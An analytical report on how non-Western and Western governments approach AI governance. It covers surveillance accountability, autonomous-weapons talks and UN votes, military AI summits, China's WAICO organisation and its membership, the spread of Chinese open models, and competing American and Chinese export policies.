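Chinese and Russian diplomats can fairly call Western criticism selective. But counting cameras is not enough to compare countries, since London and Xinjiang can use the same model. It also matters whether people can challenge surveillance in court and whether the state obeys the ruling. In 2020 an English appeal court ruled for Ed Bridges, a resident who had challenged the use of facial recognition by police in South Wales. It found that use unlawful, and the police had to change their rules. Glukhin also won his case against Russia, but only at the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings Russia no longer follows.

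Neither the Rio statement nor the Bishkek Declaration requires its signatories to censor or spy, and Chinese, Russian and Gulf officials did both without either text. But people under surveillance cannot use these texts against a government, and governments can cite the Bishkek Declaration to dismiss foreign criticism. In Brazil, where courts are independent, this lack of recourse probably makes little difference. In Belarus or Tajikistan, the declaration gives a little diplomatic cover to powers the state already has.

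## What rules do these governments accept for military AI?

BRICS leaders wrote in Rio that humans must keep ultimate authority over AI, but their guidelines "strictly refer" to non-military AI, according to the introduction to the BRICS statement. The same limit applies to Russia's ethics code, the WAICO agreement and the American and Chinese resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted in March and July 2024. The strictest Western texts, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, also exclude defence. Non-Western governments set out their positions on weapons in papers for arms control talks, in UN votes and in the declarations of a separate series of summits.

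BRICS leaders did not explain the exclusion, but the group works by consensus, and its members would probably have struggled to agree on military AI. In July 2025 Russia was at war in Ukraine, American and Israeli aircraft had bombed Iran the month before, and India and China still had large forces near their disputed border. Brazil wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons, while Russia opposed any new treaty. A paragraph on weapons that all ten members could accept would have contained very little, and Brazil could have lost its passages on jobs and copyright in an argument over it.

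### What everyone has agreed in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained. Since 2017 a group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons, usually described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

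By 2019 the group's members, including China, India, Russia and the United States, had agreed that international humanitarian law (the law that protects civilians and others in war) applies to these weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. This agreement is the closest thing to a rule on military AI that all of these governments accept, but it does not specify how much control a person must have before a strike.

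The group has spent most of its time since then on that gap. From 2024 its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Many states wanted two levels of rules, with a ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limits on all the others. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe how delegations divided over the details in 2025:

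- China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Most others wanted to drop it because it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property.
- India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the rules too much.
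- Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but India and Israel had reservations. Pakistan and Austria argued that humanitarian law already requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance and denied that it was a legal duty.

None of these disputes divides Western governments from non-Western ones. India and Pakistan disagreed about human control, and China and the United States wanted the same narrow title.

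In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Agreement seems to have required major concessions. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, reported that wording on human control and protection had disappeared from the draft after three years of talks.

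### What each government wants

Russia opposes any new binding treaty. In its papers for the Geneva group, it has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons can spare civilians by being more accurate than human operators. American officials have made a similar argument about accuracy. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons, but says each state should decide how, for example by limiting the targets, the area or the length of a mission. When UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI more broadly, the Russian delegate was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures" (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

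China supports banning only a very small class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it called a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, operates without human control for its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do things its makers did not expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time.

Critics usually read China's paper as calling a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features. On that reading, the ban would cover almost nothing. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets but had an off switch would probably be allowed. Still, China has said it could support a binding agreement on the worst weapons, which is further than Russia has gone. Its 2023 AI initiative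 also has a sentence urging countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. China is therefore one of the few governments to mention military AI in a framework it promotes abroad.

India's position is mostly about keeping talks on autonomous weapons in the Geneva group, where the main military powers take part. It also considers a binding treaty premature. In December 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that a second process would duplicate the Geneva talks. Geneva's consensus rule also suits India, which has hostile neighbours and a growing drone industry, because other countries cannot outvote it there.

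Saudi Arabia abstained in UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and on military AI in 2025. The UAE abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 but has neither opposed nor abstained on a resolution on them since. Neither country includes military rules in the AI principles it promotes. The UAE's state-owned arms group, EDGE, makes and exports drones, so the government has a commercial reason to avoid strict limits, however it votes at the UN.

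Brazil is the clearest supporter of new rules among the BRICS members. In September 2025 it spoke in Geneva for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, though the statement did not specify that the result should be binding. No other BRICS member was among the 42. Some, such as Iran and Indonesia, are not parties to the convention, but that did not stop Thailand and Kiribati from endorsing the statement as observers. The 42 also included France, Germany, Italy and two SCO members, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. Kazakhstan had gone further in 2023, when it and 13 other countries, most of them Latin American, proposed a draft protocol on autonomous weapons.

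### How they voted in the General Assembly

Each year the UN General Assembly votes on two non-binding resolutions about military AI. Austria leads the one on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea lead a broader one on AI in the military domain, which also covers uses such as software that recommends targets. The 2026 figures are from the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

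| Year | Autonomous weapons | AI in the military domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining |
| 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining |
| 2026 (committee) | 163 for | 171 for |

In the 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons, Belarus, North Korea and Russia were opposed, and China, India, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). A year later, Burundi, Israel and the United States joined the opponents, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained again, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). India, which had voted against in 2023, was on neither list, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

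One BRICS member voted against the 2025 resolution, two abstained, and seven did neither. The SCO was more divided. Belarus and Russia voted against, China and Iran abstained, and the other six members did neither. On the broader resolution that year, Russia again voted against, and Belarus, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. China did neither, and appears more comfortable with a general discussion of military AI than with one that leads towards a treaty on particular weapons.

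Support at the committee stage grew in 2026. The number of states backing the autonomous weapons resolution rose from 156 to 163, according to headlines from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025; *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Votes for the broader resolution rose from 166 to 171. That resolution now provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*).

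These large majorities commit governments to little. In 2025 the Assembly asked the parties to the Geneva convention only to work towards completing the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations", and a government can vote for that while building the weapons. Agreeing to negotiate is a slightly stronger commitment. By September 2026 just over 70 states had supported the Geneva text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which is less than half the number that vote for the Assembly's resolution.

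### Three summits and the American reversal

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on responsible military AI. The summits' declarations are not legally binding and cover military AI in general, including logistics and intelligence as well as weapons.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes | No |
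| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No |

China signed the first text, at The Hague, which mainly called for responsible use and further discussion. It attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse a more practical "blueprint" covering risk assessments and human control. The hosts did not invite Russia to either summit because of its war in Ukraine. At the later A Coruña summit, Canada, France, Germany and Britain still signed a list of 20 principles, but the United States and China, the two largest military spenders, did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their rivals do.

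The United States changed its position abruptly. In 2023, the Biden administration launched its own political declaration on military AI at The Hague. More than 50 countries endorsed it, including Bahrain but not China, India or Russia. In 2024 the United States voted for both of the Assembly's resolutions, but in 2025, under President Trump, it voted against both. American diplomats said the broader one risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American officials make the same objection to UN work on civilian AI.

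The United States also stayed away from the June 2026 meeting in Geneva, where delegates discussed the Maven system, which American forces had used that year to help find targets in Iran. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They could not agree on any, though most thought more consultations would be useful.

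A third vote, on nuclear weapons, divided governments differently. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France, Britain and the United States voted against, alongside Russia, Israel and North Korea, while China, India and Pakistan did not. France, Britain and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that principle together in 2024. The three Western powers presumably objected to non-nuclear states telling them what to do about their arsenals.

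### The West and the rest, or the strong and the others?

The United States and Russia oppose the same resolutions on military AI, while Brazil, Kazakhstan and Pakistan are closer to Germany than to either of them, so the votes do not divide Western from non-Western governments. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel as the countries against binding measures in Geneva. All three have advanced arms industries and have fought wars recently.

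A division between the leading military powers and everyone else fits better, but not perfectly. France and Britain have strong armed forces and still support the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, while China usually abstains. Many of the doubters are not leading powers. In 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, most likely because they expected Russia to ignore any rules that bound them. By 2025 only Poland of the six still abstained. Iran and Saudi Arabia also have dangerous neighbours. Resistance to a treaty therefore seems strongest among governments that already have these weapons or think they may soon need them.

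In November 2026 Brazil, which had campaigned for negotiations, joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that the parties to the Geneva convention start work on a rulebook. The proposal needed consensus but did not get it. After a week of talks the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press. António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia for the outcome, but also the United States.

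Supporters of a treaty could move negotiations out of Geneva. The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote. Bruun and colleagues point out that governments agreed the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the UN. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined either treaty. Brazil joined the landmine ban but not the ban on cluster munitions, which Brazilian companies have manufactured.

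## Do the frameworks build lasting coalitions?

Countries that endorse the same civilian AI principles often vote differently on weapons, so shared endorsements are a weak predictor of what governments will do together. Membership of WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is a better test because joining requires more of a government than endorsing a declaration. Its membership list shows a small, steady core of China's partners and a wider group that avoids exclusive commitments.

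### Who belongs to what

The list of 37 members that SESEC published in August 2026 can be compared with the other groups these governments use.

| Group | Members | Signed the WAICO agreement | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO | 10 | 9 | India |
| BRICS | 10, or 11 with Saudi Arabia | 7 | India, Egypt, UAE (and Saudi Arabia) |
| BRICS partner countries (July 2025) | 10 | 6 | Bolivia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda |
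| ASEAN | 11 | 7 | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste |
| Digital Cooperation Organization, based in Riyadh | 16 | 2 | All but Oman and Pakistan |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | 6 | 1 | All but Oman |
| G7 | 7 | 0 | All |

The SCO is the core of China's coalition and has followed China more consistently than any other group in the table. All nine governments that issued the Tianjin statement on AI in September 2025 had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026.

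But 24 of the 37 members belong to neither the SCO nor BRICS, so China did more than relabel two existing groups. Most of the 24 are African or Southeast Asian. The membership hardly overlaps with that of Saudi Arabia's digital organisation, which suggests that Beijing and Riyadh are recruiting largely different countries.

Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributed the United States' absence to its dislike of AI regulation and the EU's to the AI Act, which it described as unlikely to be compatible with WAICO. It also said the rest of Europe was absent, citing the Council of Europe's approach based on human rights. That was not quite right even in July, because Serbia, a Council of Europe member, signed on the first day. Georgia, another member, signed two weeks later.

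WAICO grew quickly and then stopped growing. The 38th signatory had joined by 19 August, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The total was still 38 on 9 November, when Xinhua reported that a foreign ministry spokesman had invited more countries to join.

It is also small compared with China's earlier successes. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building, and over 100 of them have not joined.

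### What a costly signature shows

A signature is evidence of commitment only if an uncommitted government would have hesitated to sign. Almost any government could endorse the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026, since it contained no obligations, dues or deadlines. TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit Declaration* gives the final count. The endorsers include at least 13 of WAICO's members, as well as governments at war with each other. The list is evidence of skilful drafting by India, but it is very little evidence of what the endorsers have in common.

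Joining WAICO has greater drawbacks. Members will owe annual dues, but for many of them American displeasure is the larger concern. Five days after Indonesia signed, *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that membership could limit the country's access to American models and proprietary technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted high-level representatives of around 80 countries and international organisations at that week's meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, but most of the countries evidently decided against joining because the drawbacks were too great or the benefits too small.

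Joining despite these drawbacks shows that a government is willing to be seen in an organisation led by China, but not that it believes in the organisation's principles, because the agreement does not require members to change how they govern AI. The drawbacks of signing are the same for Belarus and Brazil. An agreement that bound a government's own companies or police would be better evidence of belief. Brazil's AI bill would do that, but it is unrelated to WAICO.

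Ninety-one governments and organisations endorsed the less demanding text, and 38 governments signed the treaty. A government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is expected not to undermine the treaty's purpose, but is not yet bound by its terms. As of early November, the only known ratification was by China, which wrote the treaty. Its spokesman presented the ratification as proof of sincerity.

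How a government signs can also be informative. Some governments sent deputy prime ministers to the July ceremony. Vietnam signed two weeks later through the chargé d'affaires at its Beijing embassy, the diplomat who stands in for an ambassador, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The reason may be routine, such as a vacant post, but Vietnam may also have wanted to join quietly because it exports far more to the United States than to any other country.

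Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Forms New Global Mediation Group with Dozens of Countries* (2025) reports that over 30 countries joined China in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025 in signing a convention on an International Organization for Mediation, which settles disputes. The four countries that the article names, Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba, all later signed the WAICO agreement. Mediation has little to do with AI, so part of WAICO's membership probably reflects a willingness to join what China sets up, whatever the subject.

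The mediation body's launch is also a rough benchmark for WAICO's. The body was inaugurated less than five months after the signing, with representatives of more than 30 founding members present, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to join IOMed* (2025). To match that pace, WAICO would have had to open by the first week of December 2026, but in November it still needed two ratifications.

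### What members are offered, and whether they have to sign for it

Chinese officials talk about principles and practical help together. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion article on the state website China.org.cn, argues that the true test of a technology is how it is governed and who can access it. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW was more detached, saying that China was "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

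If help were the payment for signatures, countries that did not sign should go without it. Mostly they do not.

| Chinese offer | Open to | WAICO membership needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places over five years | Developing countries | No |
| AI application centres | ASEAN, Arab League, African Union, Latin American states, SCO, BRICS | No |
| Grants and loans announced in Tianjin | SCO members and their banks | No |
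| Open models | Anyone with a computer that can run them | No |
| Data centres and networks | Governments and companies that can pay or borrow | No |
| Matching of AI buyers with suppliers | WAICO members | Yes |

India has refused to join but would still be entitled to use the centres promised to BRICS and the SCO, and Thailand could use the one promised to ASEAN. Only the matching service is reserved for members. It does not exist yet, and Chinese companies would probably provide it to any paying customer.

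A simple trade of signatures for benefits is therefore hard to find, but a looser exchange is still plausible. A ministry in Lusaka or Phnom Penh may expect Chinese officials to remember who came to Shanghai when they choose who gets the training places, or which 30 countries get help with the weather-warning system. If they do, the countries that came should appear more often in the lists of trainees and projects over the next few years.

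### Who uses Chinese models abroad

The most valuable thing China offers, its companies' open models, is also the one with the fewest strings.

Downloads are one measure of the popularity of Chinese models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that these models made up about 17 per cent of downloads from the Hugging Face website in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Download counts do not show who used a model or for what, and one engineer running automatic tests can account for thousands of downloads.

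In January 2026, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated how much of each country's chatbot use went to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a free app. DeepSeek's share was more than half in Belarus, about half in Cuba, over 40 per cent in Russia and roughly a quarter in Iran and Syria. In Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe it was between a tenth and a seventh, well above the company's share in Europe or North America. The estimates are approximate, because Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and made them from its own data. They also cover an app that runs on DeepSeek's servers, not a model that a ministry has downloaded and controls.

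Four of the five countries at the top of that ranking have signed the WAICO agreement, but their high positions may reflect a lack of alternatives rather than alignment with China. OpenAI and other American companies do not offer their services in Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran or Syria, so people there have fewer chatbots to choose from.

The African figures allow a better comparison, because American chatbots are available in most of those countries. DeepSeek use was similar in Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe, though only Ethiopia has joined WAICO. People seem to use DeepSeek because it is free and works on a cheap phone, regardless of what their governments have signed.

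Developers in Uganda and Singapore also build on Chinese models, though neither country has signed in Shanghai. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built a model for more than 30 Ugandan languages on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family. Singapore's national AI programme used American models for earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model, but released one based on Qwen in November 2025.

Chinese models are therefore spreading faster and further than Chinese agreements. This helps Chinese companies and may slowly make their technical practices familiar, but it weakens WAICO as a coalition because governments have little reason to join an organization for models their citizens can download for free.

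### The American AI Exports Program

The American government has tried to compete with this since July 2025, when President Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, covering chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as farming or health. Companies whose packages the government selects get diplomatic support and access to federal loans and guarantees. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, American officials added a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that is to send volunteers to help partner countries use American AI.

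The program addresses a hardware shortage. A free Chinese model still needs a computer to run on, and most African and Central Asian governments lack hardware more than software. American companies sell the best chips, which China cannot yet match.

The program's results are harder to establish. The largest American AI deals abroad, the data-centre and chip agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, grew out of Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, two months before the order, so they did not result from the program. The order set no target for sales or for the number of countries served. Washington's other visible gain is the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 governments signed in June 2026, but this is also only a list of signatures. A better measure would be the number of packages running in countries that could not have bought them otherwise, such as Zambia or Laos, because rich Gulf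 states would have found American suppliers without help.

*Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc* (2025), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, argued that American tariffs, aid cuts and economic pressure had made the SCO's complaints about the West more credible in the Global South. A government that has just lost American health funding may be wary of building its public services on American AI, even if the loan terms are good.

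The title of the Polish paper goes too far, at least on AI. India is the best example of why resentment of Washington is not enough to build an AI coalition. The United States imposed a 50 per cent tariff on Indian goods in August 2025, and within days Modi made his first visit to China in seven years to attend the Tianjin summit. But India did not sign the AI statement that the other nine members issued there, and less than six months later it joined the American-led Pax Silica.

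### China's draft export controls

Chinese diplomats have argued since 2023 that their country shares technology while the United States restricts it. On 9 September 2026, a Xinhua reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about claims that China was "pulling up the ladder" on other developing countries. She replied that China had long been building ladders for others and cited its affordable equipment and technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

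Five weeks later, on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

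The exemption protects most of what WAICO's members use now, since nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. It offers less protection for future models, because even under simplified licensing, officials in Beijing could delay or refuse releases that Chinese companies now decide on themselves.

The line the ministry drew also matters for countries that worry about dependence. A Cambodian ministry could use a restricted Chinese model through an app without a licence being needed, but its data would go to the company's servers and the company could end the service at any time. If the Cambodian ministry wanted to keep control by running the model on its own computers in Phnom Penh, the supplier might need a licence. The draft would therefore make the more dependent arrangement easier, contrary to the aim of digital sovereignty.

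Chinese officials can fairly answer that their list is narrower than the American controls on chips, and that many Western safety researchers also worry about misuse of powerful open models and have long asked China to take it more seriously. A licence could be used to stop a dangerous release. But the draft also gives Beijing a benefit that it can grant to some countries and withhold from others, which it did not have when it recruited WAICO's members. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so Chinese officials will at least know which countries are receiving them.

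### Shared values, access or hedging?

There are three competing explanations for why governments join. They may agree with China about how the world should govern AI. They may want technology, training and money. Or they may be hedging, which means keeping good relations with both great powers so that neither can dictate to them.

Sovereignty is the value that members most clearly share. China restated it in a July 2026 paper on cyber governance for a UN meeting, asserting that states have the right to "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. Iran and Brazil can both accept that. But agreeing to leave one another alone gives members little to do together and does not limit how differently they behave.

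WAICO's members do not vote as a bloc at the UN, which confirms how little membership binds them. In 2024 the Republic of the Congo led the successful move against Russia's amendment on non-interference, yet both countries later signed the WAICO agreement. Zambia, China's partner on AI at the UN, abstained on Russia's AI draft in November 2026. On autonomous weapons, Russia, China and Brazil take three different positions. The evidence is thin because the Assembly adopts most texts on civilian AI without a vote.

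Members mention access to technology and expertise far more than principles when they explain why they joined. Oman's undersecretary hoped for expertise and technology, and Cambodia's prime minister hoped for models and computing power. Ethiopia's technology ministry linked membership to "digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Governments tend to give reasons that sound good at home, and Ethiopia's were reported by a state news agency, but it would be odd for so many ministers to stress technology if principles were the main attraction.

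A country's needs do not predict whether it signs. Kenya and Tanzania signed while Uganda, Rwanda and Ghana did not, although all five want much the same things. Countries can also get the benefits without signing.

The best evidence of hedging is that some countries have joined more than one group. Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in the OECD's partnership on AI. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It has therefore signed two AI treaties with very different sponsors and is bound by neither. Indonesia was discussing chip assembly and AI infrastructure with Indian companies in New Delhi five months before it signed in Shanghai.

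In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips and DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the statement soon afterwards, while the government was trying to secure American chips. A year later Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement, which offended Washington less than the Huawei chips would have.

Hedging does not explain Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, though. They have little or no access to advanced American technology, so they cannot balance between two suppliers. WAICO is one of the few AI organisations where they are welcome.

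| Explanation | Members it fits best | Evidence against it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | The nine SCO states | Members vote differently at the UN | Members write the same duties into their own laws |
| Access | Ethiopia, Cambodia, Oman | Benefits do not require a signature | Trainees, projects and export licences go mainly to members |
| Hedging | Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Vietnam, Brazil | Some members have no second supplier | Members join both camps and ratify slowly |

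Most members outside the SCO probably joined to hedge between the two powers, and partly in the hope of gaining access to technology. Agreement about sovereignty makes the text easy to sign but does not seem to be why they sign it. This judgement is tentative because hedging and seeking access lead to much the same behaviour while both powers are making offers. If one power demanded more in return, a country that mainly wants technology should move to whichever power offers better terms, while a hedging country should accept worse terms to keep ties with both.

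Washington's draft letter warning governments against "duplicative" initiatives would test whether the coalition lasts, if officials sent it. So would a final Chinese export list that granted easier licences to WAICO's members. Researchers could also compare members' UN votes on AI before and after they joined with those of similar countries that stayed out. Without that comparison, a high rate of agreement with China would not show that joining had changed their votes, since most developing countries already voted with China often.

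### How long it might last

UNU (2026), the United Nations' university, calls leaving international organisations the "strategy du jour". It cites Brexit and the American plan to leave 66 international bodies, and adds that countries in the Global South also leave such organisations.

Countries also leave Chinese-led projects. Panama joined the Belt and Road programme in 2017 and announced in February 2025 that it was leaving, days after a visit by the American secretary of state. A change of government can have the same effect as foreign pressure. Argentina accepted an invitation to join BRICS in 2023, but a new president reversed the decision four months later.

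WAICO's loose terms make it less fragile than this implies. A member that disagrees with a Chinese proposal can ignore most of what the organisation does, so it has little need to leave. The likelier danger is that members stay on the list but stop taking part, as happens in many organisations that ask very little of them. Members will have to commit something when they ratify, and again when the council bills them for annual dues. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks how the organisation will balance training them with setting standards. If only a few can follow the technical work, Chinese experts will do most of it, and hedgers such as Brazil and Indonesia will have to decide whether to spend money and staff on challenging them.
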